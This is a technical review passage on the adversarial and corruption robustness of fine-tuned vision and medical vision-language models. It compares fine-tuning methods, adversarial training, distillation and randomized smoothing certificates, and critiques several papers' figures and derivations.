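The clearest results come from Caltech-256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 256 categories. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

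The early rise in accuracy under attack is weak evidence about robustness. Fine-tuning began with a new, randomly initialized output layer, so the model could only guess among the 256 categories at first, and accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy. The later fall is much better evidence, because accuracy under attack went down while clean accuracy was still rising. A flaw in the attack is also unlikely to have caused the fall. As a classifier becomes more confident, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss tends to shrink, which would weaken PGD and hide a decline.

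But the experiment didn't measure robustness before fine-tuning, because the original model couldn't name the new categories. It shows that the model was less robust after long fine-tuning than after short fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning made a robust model fragile.

### Robust and non-robust features

Li and colleagues think their models first learned features that survive small perturbations, then gained the last few points of accuracy from features that don't. The idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average:

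E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it misleading. On a chest X-ray, the outline of an enlarged heart might be a robust feature, while a faint texture from a scanner that a hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients might be a non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards both kinds because the reward is based only on how well a feature predicts the label.

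To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a standard classifier gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabelled the images to match. A picture labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. A new classifier trained on these images did well on unaltered, correctly labelled test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class of unaltered images.

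Non-robust features may not explain every adversarial perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Li and colleagues didn't measure which features their models relied on, so their explanation for the falling curve is plausible but untested.

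### A linear model, and an error in it

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple example to prove that high accuracy can require non-robust features. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label y (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

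Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 (2η) against the label reverses the average's mean, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same shift barely affects the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under an attack that can shift each feature by 2η or more.

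Li and colleagues extend the example to fine-tuning. Their pre-trained classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of the weights. They calculate that the score for the correct label has a mean of (k + d)η/d and a variance of (k + d)/d². For 99% accuracy, the mean must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so

η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so k = d and the bound falls from 2.33/√d to 2.33/√(2d). Li and colleagues conclude that updating more weights lets a model reach high accuracy with weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

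The variance is wrong for the classifier they describe. It would be right if the k updates acted on k new, independent features, but they act on features the classifier already uses. Those features now have a weight of 2/d, and doubling a weight quadruples its contribution to the variance. The total is (d − k)/d² + 4k/d², or (d + 3k)/d², and the corrected bound is

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

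| Weights updated, out of 10,000 | Published bound on η | Corrected bound on η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 3,333 | 0.0202 | 0.0247 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

Full fine-tuning leaves the corrected bound unchanged because, in this example, it only doubles every weight. The score also doubles, but its sign stays the same, and so does every answer. Updating only some of the weights raises the bound by up to 6%, so it never lets the classifier work with weaker features.

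Even if the updates did bring in new features, the derivation would have a second problem. In this example, η is a property of the data that fine-tuning can't change. An attacker brings the average score to zero by shifting each weak feature by η, whatever the value of k. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more fragile than LoRA. The measured fall from about 25% to 10% doesn't depend on the derivation.

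### LoRA, full fine-tuning and bias-only tuning

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted each saved version of a model by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Method | What it trains | Share of weights (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
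|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only (BitFit) | Constants added inside each layer | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | Low-rank matrices | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 100 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | Small added layers | 2.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | Compressed adapter layers | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
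| (IA)³ | Scaling factors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Output layer only | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Bias-only tuning scored higher than LoRA and full fine-tuning on all five datasets. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on all but Caltech-256. The number of weights updated doesn't explain the ranking, because linear probing updates the fewest and had the lowest score on three datasets. Every method scored lower on CIFAR-10, which has 10 easy categories, than on Caltech-256, contrary to the linear model's prediction that simpler tasks are safer. Enlarging CIFAR-10's very small images for the model may have affected this result.

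In the paper's summary, Compacter beats the average by 57.5% on Caltech-256, and in the main text, it does so by 24% on Stanford Dogs. The scores in the table show the reverse, so the two figures seem to be swapped.

A high peak can also make the area large, even if the finished model is fragile. The area can't exceed the highest clean accuracy multiplied by the highest accuracy under attack. Bias-only tuning must therefore have reached at least 33% under attack at some point on Caltech-256, well above the typical peak of about 25%. Li and colleagues note that such simple methods reach higher peaks but then decline faster. By the end of training, accuracy under attack had fallen to about 10% for bias-only tuning, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. On this dataset, the stopping point seems to have mattered more than the choice among these four methods.

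The decline was steepest on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets, where accuracy under attack dropped sharply as clean accuracy gained its last 10 points. Li and colleagues suggest that telling 200 bird species apart forces a model to use finer and more fragile details. Many diagnoses also depend on fine details, so medical fine-tuning could have the same effect, but none of the datasets tested was medical. On Places365, a set of about 1.8 million photographs of scenes, Li and colleagues report clean accuracy of only about 50% and accuracy under attack of about 5%, too low to show a clear trend.

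*The Geometry of Robustness*, by Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, describes a similar tension in VLMs. It reports that existing methods for robust fine-tuning achieve at most two of three goals: accuracy on the target task, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, and adversarial robustness.

If the decline on Caltech-256 also occurs in medical VLMs, it could explain part of the fall from 95% to about 25% that Pramana and colleagues found.

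### Freezing the encoder in medical classifiers

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, ran gradient-based attacks on medical models after federated learning, where hospitals keep their images and send only weight updates to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The team simulated five hospitals and used the image-text model CLIP to classify images, so they didn't test medical VQA.

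The main experiments froze CLIP's vision encoder and trained only a classification layer. An extra test on OrganAMNIST, a set of CT images showing 11 organs, fine-tuned the whole model. The table gives accuracy (%) under PGD attacks with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, for four ways of combining the hospitals' updates.

| Method | Frozen encoder, clean | Frozen, 0.01 | Frozen, 0.05 | Fully fine-tuned, 0.01 | Fully fine-tuned, 0.05 |
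|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (averages all updates) | 90.1 | 77.0 | 49.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| FedProx (limits drift from the shared model) | 76.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 74.8 |
| FedBN (keeps normalization layers local) | 72.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 89.3 |
| FedPer (keeps the classification layer local) | 40.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 82.1 |

With three of the four methods, the fully fine-tuned model was far more accurate under attack than the model with a frozen encoder, even though Fime and colleagues say they froze the encoder partly to preserve its robustness. FedAvg is the exception, probably because its full fine-tuning failed. The weaker attack changed only 8.8% of that model's correct answers, which implies that the model was right about 6% of the time on clean images, below the 9% expected from guessing.

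However, the high scores after full fine-tuning are hard to believe. Li and colleagues' fully fine-tuned classifier fell to about 10% on Caltech-256 at a budget of 1/255 (about 0.004), so an accuracy of 89.3% at 0.05 would be remarkable for a model with no adversarial training. Fime and colleagues' PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0006 at the 0.01 budget and ten of 0.003 at the 0.05 budget, so starting from the original image, it could use only 60% of each budget. The one-step FGSM attack used the whole budget, and at 0.01 it lowered FedAvg's accuracy with a frozen encoder to 66.3%, further than PGD did.

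The low scores with a frozen encoder are more convincing, because a stronger attack could only lower them further. They show that freezing the encoder doesn't keep a medical model safe. The damage varied a lot between tasks. At the smaller budget, PGD lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 84.7% to 37.8% on tissue slides and from 59.0% to 3.7% on kidney cells. The study didn't include a model trained centrally on all the data, so it can't show whether federated learning itself made anything worse.

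### Fine-tuned medical models on corrupted images

Several studies of medical fine-tuning use corruptions instead of attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs with 40 kinds of image change, including noise, blur, metal streaks on CT scans and staining differences on tissue slides. Each change had five levels of severity, set using an index of similarity to the original image.

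Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma to draw a box around a finding in an image, applying LoRA to the attention layers of its vision encoder. Accuracy on this task fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on corrupted ones. For MedGemma 1.5, it fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. Without fine-tuning, MedGemma lost only 3.1 points on questions from OmniMedVQA. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning improves performance on a task but reduces robustness.

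But the task changed along with the training. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Moving a perfect box sideways by just over a third of its width makes it wrong, while a multiple-choice answer can be right even if the model reads the image much less precisely. The corruptions also included rotating, scaling and shifting the image, and there is no mention in the paper of whether the team moved the reference boxes to match. If it didn't, some correct answers would have counted as wrong.

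Results from other models don't fit a simple link between fine-tuning and fragility either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team didn't fine-tune, lost 36.1 of its 67.0 points on the OmniMedVQA questions. The general-purpose models scored only 0–10% on drawing boxes without fine-tuning, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. A fairer test would fine-tune MedGemma on multiple-choice questions and compare its losses on those questions before and after fine-tuning.

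The size of the 43-point drop is also uncertain. The two most harmful corruptions for drawing boxes, compression and Gaussian noise, caused drops of 32.9 and 32.6 points. MedGemma's average loss can't be larger than its loss from the worst corruption, so the figures must cover different models or levels of severity.

### Why the ranking of LoRA changes

Cui and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning methods is better controlled because the task stays the same. They fine-tuned two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which outline organs or lesions. They scored the models from 0 to 1 by how much the predicted outlines overlapped with the correct ones. On average, corruption lowered the score by 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning. The table gives each dataset's clean score, with the average loss from general corruptions such as noise and blur in brackets.

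| Images | MedSAM, full | MedSAM, LoRA | SAM-Med2D, full | SAM-Med2D, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.953 (0.020) | 0.926 (0.015) | 0.944 (0.029) | 0.921 (0.106) |
| Brain tumours | 0.878 (0.022) | 0.762 (0.014) | 0.859 (0.024) | 0.730 (0.045) |
| Eye, optic disc | 0.952 (0.011) | 0.919 (0.048) | 0.950 (0.010) | 0.844 (0.063) |
| Eye, optic cup | 0.907 (0.007) | 0.761 (0.021) | 0.899 (0.002) | 0.713 (0.001) |
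| Endoscopy | 0.862 (0.046) | 0.795 (0.030) | 0.826 (0.042) | 0.628 (0.048) |

LoRA's poor average comes mostly from SAM-Med2D. With MedSAM, LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning on three of the five datasets. LoRA also had a lower clean score in all ten comparisons, which suggests that it hadn't learned the tasks as well. Cui and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every method. Li and colleagues searched for the best setting for each method on Caltech-256 and chose 0.0001 for full fine-tuning but 0.0005 for LoRA. Some of LoRA's apparent fragility may therefore come from undertraining.

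The type of image change matters too. Li and colleagues ranked LoRA above full fine-tuning on four of five datasets under adversarial perturbations. They also trained models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs and sketches. Full fine-tuning was the most accurate on the unfamiliar styles, at about 73%, and linear probing was the least accurate, at about 61%. Accuracy on these styles levelled off during training, whereas accuracy under attack fell sharply. LoRA could therefore be more robust than full fine-tuning to attacks but less robust to corruption.

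Which part of the model is fine-tuned may also matter. *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and Micky C., 2026) reports that, in this family of segmentation models, the image encoder holds most of the medical knowledge, while the decoder, which draws the outline, largely determines robustness to corruption. The researchers combined a medical encoder with a decoder from a corruption-resistant model, then fine-tuned only the decoder on 35 medical datasets. The combined model's overlap score on degraded images was 0.719, compared with 0.613 for the original general model. Some of that gain must come from the medical training, which the general model lacked. Cui and colleagues found the same average loss, 0.029, whether they tuned only the encoder or only the decoder.

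### Unfamiliar patients, scans and questions

*SURE-VQA* compares full fine-tuning, LoRA, (IA)³ and prompt tuning (which trains a few extra input vectors) on medical VQA. The researchers trained models on one kind of data and tested them on another, such as training on CT and MRI scans and testing on X-rays, or training on patients over 60 and testing on patients under 40. They measured relative robustness, the share of a model's normal score that it kept on the unfamiliar data.

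No fine-tuning method was consistently the most robust. LoRA scored highest on familiar data, but on SLAKE's closed questions it kept only 48% of its accuracy, compared with 65% for prompt tuning and 68% for (IA)³. LoRA's starting score was only slightly higher, which can't explain that gap. Full fine-tuning often did no better than always giving the most common answer, so its robustness is hard to judge.

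The kind of shift generally affected robustness more than the fine-tuning method did. When test questions covered topics missing from the training questions, models kept 54% of their score on closed questions and 98% on open ones in the SLAKE dataset. In the OVQA dataset, they kept 94% on closed questions and 63% on open ones. The researchers think models did best where the training data contained similar questions. On chest X-rays, scores didn't fall when the patients' age, sex or ethnicity differed from the training data, but models answered only 61% of closed questions correctly to begin with.

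The study also compared LLaVA-Med with the general-purpose LLaVA after fine-tuning both on the same data. Their answers were equally good on 64% to 90% of questions, and neither model had a clear overall advantage. Medical training before the final fine-tuning therefore made little difference to these results. None of the tests used adversarial images.

### Medical and general models in pairs

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA with LLaVA-Med and Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B. The study changed the wording of the questions but not the images. Each of its four diagnostic tasks used 50 images with the disease and 50 without. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 for pneumonia on chest X-rays when the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

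| Question | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| A) No pneumonia, B) Pneumonia | 52 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| Does it contain pneumonia? | 15 | 72 | 64 | 50 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 41 | 76 | 55 | 50 |

Swapping the two options raised MedGemma's score by 19 points. Judging by the published F1 scores, it found 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with one order and 25 with the other, with no false alarms either time. Gemma 3's score changed by only 4 points, but it refused to answer 84 times when asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia. So medical training made the model more sensitive to the order of the options and much less likely to refuse.

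LLaVA-Med scored 50 every time because it answered each question with the same "yes" or "no" for every image, so its stable score is not evidence of robustness.

These results complicate any test of how fine-tuning affects robustness to attack. Swapping two answer options changed MedGemma 4B's score by more than Banerjee and Saifuddin's per-pixel attack changed MedGemma 27B's overall ReXVQA score. A comparison of Gemma 3 and MedGemma under attack would therefore need several wordings of each question, with a new perturbation for each wording if the attack targets the answer.

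## Adversarial fine-tuning and certified smoothing

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on clean images, so it does not discourage a model from relying on features that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training perturbs the training images with an attack on the current model, then trains the model to answer correctly despite the perturbations. It offers no guarantee against untested attacks, which randomized smoothing does provide, but so far only for very small perturbations.

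### Training as a min-max problem

If θ stands for the model's weights, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, q, y; θ) ]

In each training step, the developer first runs a few rounds of PGD to find a harmful δ for the current weights. This is the inner maximization, which represents the attacker's problem. The developer then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on x + δ, which is the outer minimization. With five rounds of PGD, a batch takes about six forward and backward passes instead of one.

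The example by Tsipras and colleagues shows why adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the model relies on the weak features, which give nearly perfect accuracy until someone attacks. Adversarial training shifts the model towards the strong feature, which predicts the label correctly only 95% of the time but barely changes under attack.

### SafeMed-R1's two stages

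Pramana and colleagues trained defended versions of both their Qwen3-VL-4B variants and called the result SafeMed-R1. In the first, supervised stage, PGD generates perturbations that raise the cross-entropy loss on the reference output, and the model learns to produce that output despite them. Training alternates between perturbed and clean batches. Training for the direct-answer variant ends after this stage.

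The reasoning variant goes on to GRPO, where the model tries to earn a high reward and the attacker tries to lower it:

max over θ of the average of [ min over δ of E[ r(Y) ] ], where the model writes Y after seeing x + δ

The reward r depends on text the model has sampled, so the attacker can't simply backpropagate from the reward to the image. A standard way around this is to sample several answers and use

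∇_δ E[ r(Y) ] = E[ r(Y) · ∇_δ log p(Y | x + δ, q) ]

Suppose two sampled explanations earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so the first is 0.3 above it and the second is 0.3 below. The attacker changes the image to make the first explanation less likely and the second more likely. GRPO then trains the model on answers the model writes for the altered image. Pramana and colleagues state the attacker's objective but don't say how they estimated its gradient.

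The reward limits what the model can learn in this stage. It comes from ArmoRM, a general reward model that reads only text, so it can't check an explanation against the X-ray. It also doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right. A fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis could therefore score well, and an attack that lowers the reward might produce bad writing instead of a bad diagnosis. This stage also penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. That penalty addresses stability more directly than the reward does, but neither was tested alone.

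### Accuracy and cost

Under PGD, the reasoning variant scored 84.45% and the direct-answer variant 82.27%, compared with about 25% for the undefended versions. Even under attack, both scored higher than the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B did on *clean* images (78.00%). The direct-answer variant had only the supervised stage, so that stage alone can account for a 56-point gain.

The defence lowered average clean accuracy by 2.7 points, to 92.77%, for the direct-answer variant and by 2.8 points, to 91.47%, for the reasoning variant. The effect varied by imaging type. The reasoning variant lost 6.9 points on ultrasound but gained 3.1 on fundus photographs.

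The training schedule, on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, lists 1,536 hours for the adversarial runs on all eight imaging types and 1,152 for the ordinary ones. That increase of a third is surprisingly small, since five attack steps on half the batches should make the supervised stage take about 3.5 times as much computation. Other figures are also inconsistent with the schedule. At the reported speed of 256 samples a second, three passes over the whole training set would take 14 minutes. The reported 4,300 kilowatt-hours, spread over 2,688 hours, averages 100 watts per processor, far below what an H200 draws under load. It is therefore unclear how much computing time and energy the defence requires.

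### What the 84% does and doesn't establish

Pramana and colleagues used PGD for both training and testing, and did not test any attack designed to defeat their defence. One such attack could target the answer letter and have the model rewrite its reasoning as the image changes. Another could disturb the vision encoder's features without targeting the answer, as in the test on MedGemma.

The description of the training attack is also inconsistent. The method section describes perturbing the image, but the appendix describes perturbing the input embeddings, with a budget of 0.01. If the appendix is right, the vision encoder never processed a perturbed image during training. A small change to an image can move the encoder's output by much more than 0.01, so it would be surprising if this training gave such strong protection against image attacks. One possible explanation for the reported robustness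 is that the test attack was weak.

Pramana and colleagues also argue that reasoning makes the model more robust, because the reasoning variant scored 2.2 points higher under attack. With 17,662 test questions, sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the variants differ in starting weights and training, and each result appears to come from a single training run. Without adversarial training, the reasoning variant did slightly worse under attack than the direct-answer one. Written reasoning also makes a model harder to attack effectively, so the same PGD attack may have been a weaker test of the reasoning variant. A fair comparison would start from one checkpoint and vary the written reasoning and the second stage separately.

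### Making the vision encoder robust

An alternative is to defend only the vision encoder and leave the language model alone. Two methods do this for CLIP, the image-text model that supplies LLaVA's encoder. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the encoder to classify perturbed ImageNet photographs by matching them to captions such as "A photo of" followed by the class name. If φ is the encoder, z the perturbed image and tₖ the text vector for class k, the loss is

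L_TeCoA = −log( exp cos(φ(z), t_y) / Σₖ exp cos(φ(z), tₖ) )

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two problems with this training method. It uses only ImageNet's class names, so it can distort features that matter for anything else. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a feature vector, but LLaVA's language model receives the vectors unnormalized and was trained on the original ones.

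Their own method, FARE, drops the labels and captions. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and minimizes

L_FARE = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The new encoder learns to give a perturbed image the same features that the old encoder gave the clean one, so a developer can swap it into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Training took two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy (%) on VQAv2 under a strong series of attacks. The number after each method is the maximum perturbation size used in training.

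| Vision encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE's clear advantage here is on clean images. At the larger training budget, TeCoA did about as well under attack but lost 11 points of clean accuracy, compared with 6 for FARE. Even the better defended models lost about half their accuracy at 4/255.

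FARE needs no labels, so a developer could apply it to MedGemma's encoder using only X-rays. FARE's training objective closely matches the attack that Banerjee and Saifuddin used on MedGemma, which pushes an image's features away from their clean values. Training on medical images would also avoid relying on robustness learned from photographs of animals and household objects.

### When adversarial training fails

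*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tests adversarial training of the rest of the model. The researchers perturbed images during LLaVA's instruction tuning, with a budget of 4/255, and updated the projector and language model. They tried this with the ordinary CLIP encoder and with one adversarially trained from scratch on web-scale image-text pairs. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four general VQA datasets, using 500 images from each. The attack is an ensemble with a budget of 8/255.

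| Vision encoder | Adversarial instruction tuning | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 54.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 36.5 | 0 |
| FARE | No | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | No | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | Yes | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With the ordinary encoder, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 18 points and did not improve robustness. The paper reports worse performance both on clean images and under attack, but VQA accuracy under this attack was already zero and could not fall further, while the average image-caption score fell only from 1.1 to zero. The large loss of clean accuracy without a gain in robustness is the more solid finding.

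A likely reason is that an attack can make an ordinary encoder's features for an X-ray resemble those for an MRI. Adversarial training would then require the language model to give different answers to nearly the same input, which could make it less accurate on clean images. With the robust encoder, adversarial training added 4.3 points under attack. Updating that encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

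SafeMed-R1 seems to contradict this result, because Pramana and colleagues also started from an ordinary model and report a gain of nearly 60 points. Multiple-choice questions are easier to defend than free-text ones, and SafeMed-R1's clean batches may have protected its clean accuracy. But SafeMed-R1 lost only 7 to 10.5 points under attack, while the best LLaVA version in the table lost 19 despite its robust encoder, so the attack on LLaVA was probably much stronger. Running the same ensemble attack on SafeMed-R1 would be the quickest way to find out how much of its 84% accuracy it would keep.

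### Smaller models and limited data

Full adversarial training is expensive, and Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, reduce the cost with LoRA. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, freezes CLIP's original weights W₀ and solves

min over A, B of max over δ of f(W₀ + BA, δ)

With 16 ImageNet photographs per class, ordinary LoRA scored 73.4% on clean images and 5.5% under PGD attack. AdvCLIP-LoRA at its strongest setting scored 67.0% on clean images and 57.6% under attack. With only one photograph per class, the same setting scored 42.9% and 22.4%, while ordinary LoRA still scored 70.2% on clean images. Such low accuracy could be a serious problem for rare diseases, where a hospital may have only a few labelled examples.

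The 57.6% accuracy under PGD is probably too high. FGSM lowered the same model's accuracy further, to 54.7%, which suggests that the PGD attack was faulty or badly tuned. The algorithm as written also averages the gradient over a batch and learns one perturbation for all its images, which is a weaker attack than learning a separate perturbation for each image. The convergence proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, and so has a single peak, but this is generally not true of deep networks.

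Medical researchers have also tried to train small robust models from large fragile ones. In *DGHFA*, presented at the MICCAI medical imaging conference in 2025, Xiao, Wu and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns from a larger teacher. The teachers were Conch, a pathology model, and CXR-CLIP, a chest X-ray model. Each student was a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained to match its teacher's outputs while classifying perturbed images correctly. Another loss term kept the student's features steady across several perturbation strengths.

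The student models beat the best earlier distillation method by 2.3 points on nine tissue types and 1.7 points on two classes of chest X-ray, averaged over four attacks at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, they scored 86.3% on the tissue images and 68.4% on the X-rays. The task was image classification, so the models couldn't answer free-form questions.

The results for undefended models cast doubt on those scores. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 44.5% accuracy on the tissue images under AutoAttack, and the fine-tuned teacher kept 63.6%. Ordinary networks usually fall close to zero at this budget, so the attacks may not have worked properly. One loss term is also not well defined as described. It subtracts the teacher's weight gradients from the student's, but the two networks have different numbers of weights. The researchers may have meant gradients with respect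 to the image, which have matching sizes.

In earlier medical work, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) used similar language for a different problem, the effect of adversarial examples in a model's *pre-training* data. They altered the images or captions in 5% to 30% of a set of radiology image-caption pairs and trained CLIP on the result. A little contamination sometimes improved performance on familiar data, but larger amounts hurt performance.

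Their remedy, RAN (rectify adversarial noise), trains a small network on top of the contaminated model's features. Three extra loss terms keep the new features close to the old ones, reduce overlap between feature dimensions and push the classes apart. On unaltered test images, RAN raised the accuracy of four existing medical models by 0.6 to 1.7 points on SLAKE, while the change on VQA-RAD ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 1.1. Han and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned models perform on images attacked at test time, so their results don't show that RAN defends against the attacks on SafeMed-R1.

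### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training can always fail against a better attack. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing how the model answers. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, asks the model the question every time and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a vote share of p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation with an L2 size below

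R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If all the other votes go to the runner-up, which is the worst case, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so the original and shifted distributions mostly overlap. If the top answer's vote share is p_A, a perturbation of size r leaves it with a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and a vote share of 90%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.32. A perturbation of size 0.16 leaves the answer with at least 74% of the votes, and one of size 0.32 leaves it with at least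 half.

The certified radius of 0.32 is much smaller than the attacks in most experiments. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each one by 4/255 gives an L2 size of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, which is 19 times the certified radius. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation at the certified radius changes each value by only a fifth of a brightness level. The smoothed model might still withstand larger attacks, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

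More noise increases the radius only if the model can still read the image. The system estimates the vote share from a limited number of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. If all 10,000 copies agree, the true share is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 3.2σ. Certifying a radius of 6.1 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of 1.9, almost twice the full range from black to white.

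Pramana and colleagues include smoothing in SafeMed-R1's design and describe how to certify an answer, but they report no certified accuracies. They say certification still takes a lot of computation for large VLMs. With 10,000 noisy copies for each of their 17,662 test questions, the model would have to generate about 177 million answers, each up to 1,024 tokens long for the reasoning variant. Their 84.45% is accuracy measured under PGD attack, without a certified guarantee.

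### Certificates for medical models

Medical models do have certified results for image classification. Medical VLMs lose accuracy on noisy images, which splits the vote that smoothing relies on. *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, addresses this without retraining the model. It learns a few input vectors that replace the words around each class name in the caption. The few-shot version learns these vectors from 16 noisy labelled images per class. The zero-shot version learns them from the test image, by making the model's average prediction over 100 noisy copies more confident.

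The table gives certified accuracy (%) for the pathology model PLIP on nine tissue types. An answer counts only if it is right and has a certified radius at least as large as the one shown. Diffusion smoothing, an earlier method, uses an image generator to remove the noise before the image is passed to the model.

| Method | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.4 | 38.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
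| Diffusion smoothing | 57.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Few-shot PromptSmooth | 78.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| Few-shot and zero-shot combined | 81.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

Even the largest radius, 1.5, covers a change of just under one brightness level to every value. The unadapted model's constant 11% is what a model would score by naming the same tissue type every time, which would make it perfectly stable but useless.

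The certificate assumes that the underlying classifier stays the same when the image changes, but the combined method's zero-shot step learns new input vectors from each test image. An attacker's altered image would therefore produce a different classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover. The few-shot version avoids this problem because its vectors are fixed in advance, so its lower scores are more reliable. Hussein and colleagues also chose the best of four noise levels for each radius, but a hospital would have to pick one level. The combined method's clean accuracy fell from 82.0% at low noise to 54.0% at the highest level.

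Results were weaker on chest X-rays. For MedCLIP on a two-class COVID-19 task, the combined method's certified accuracy fell from 69.0% at a radius of 0.1 to 52.8% at 0.5, just above the 50% expected from random guessing.

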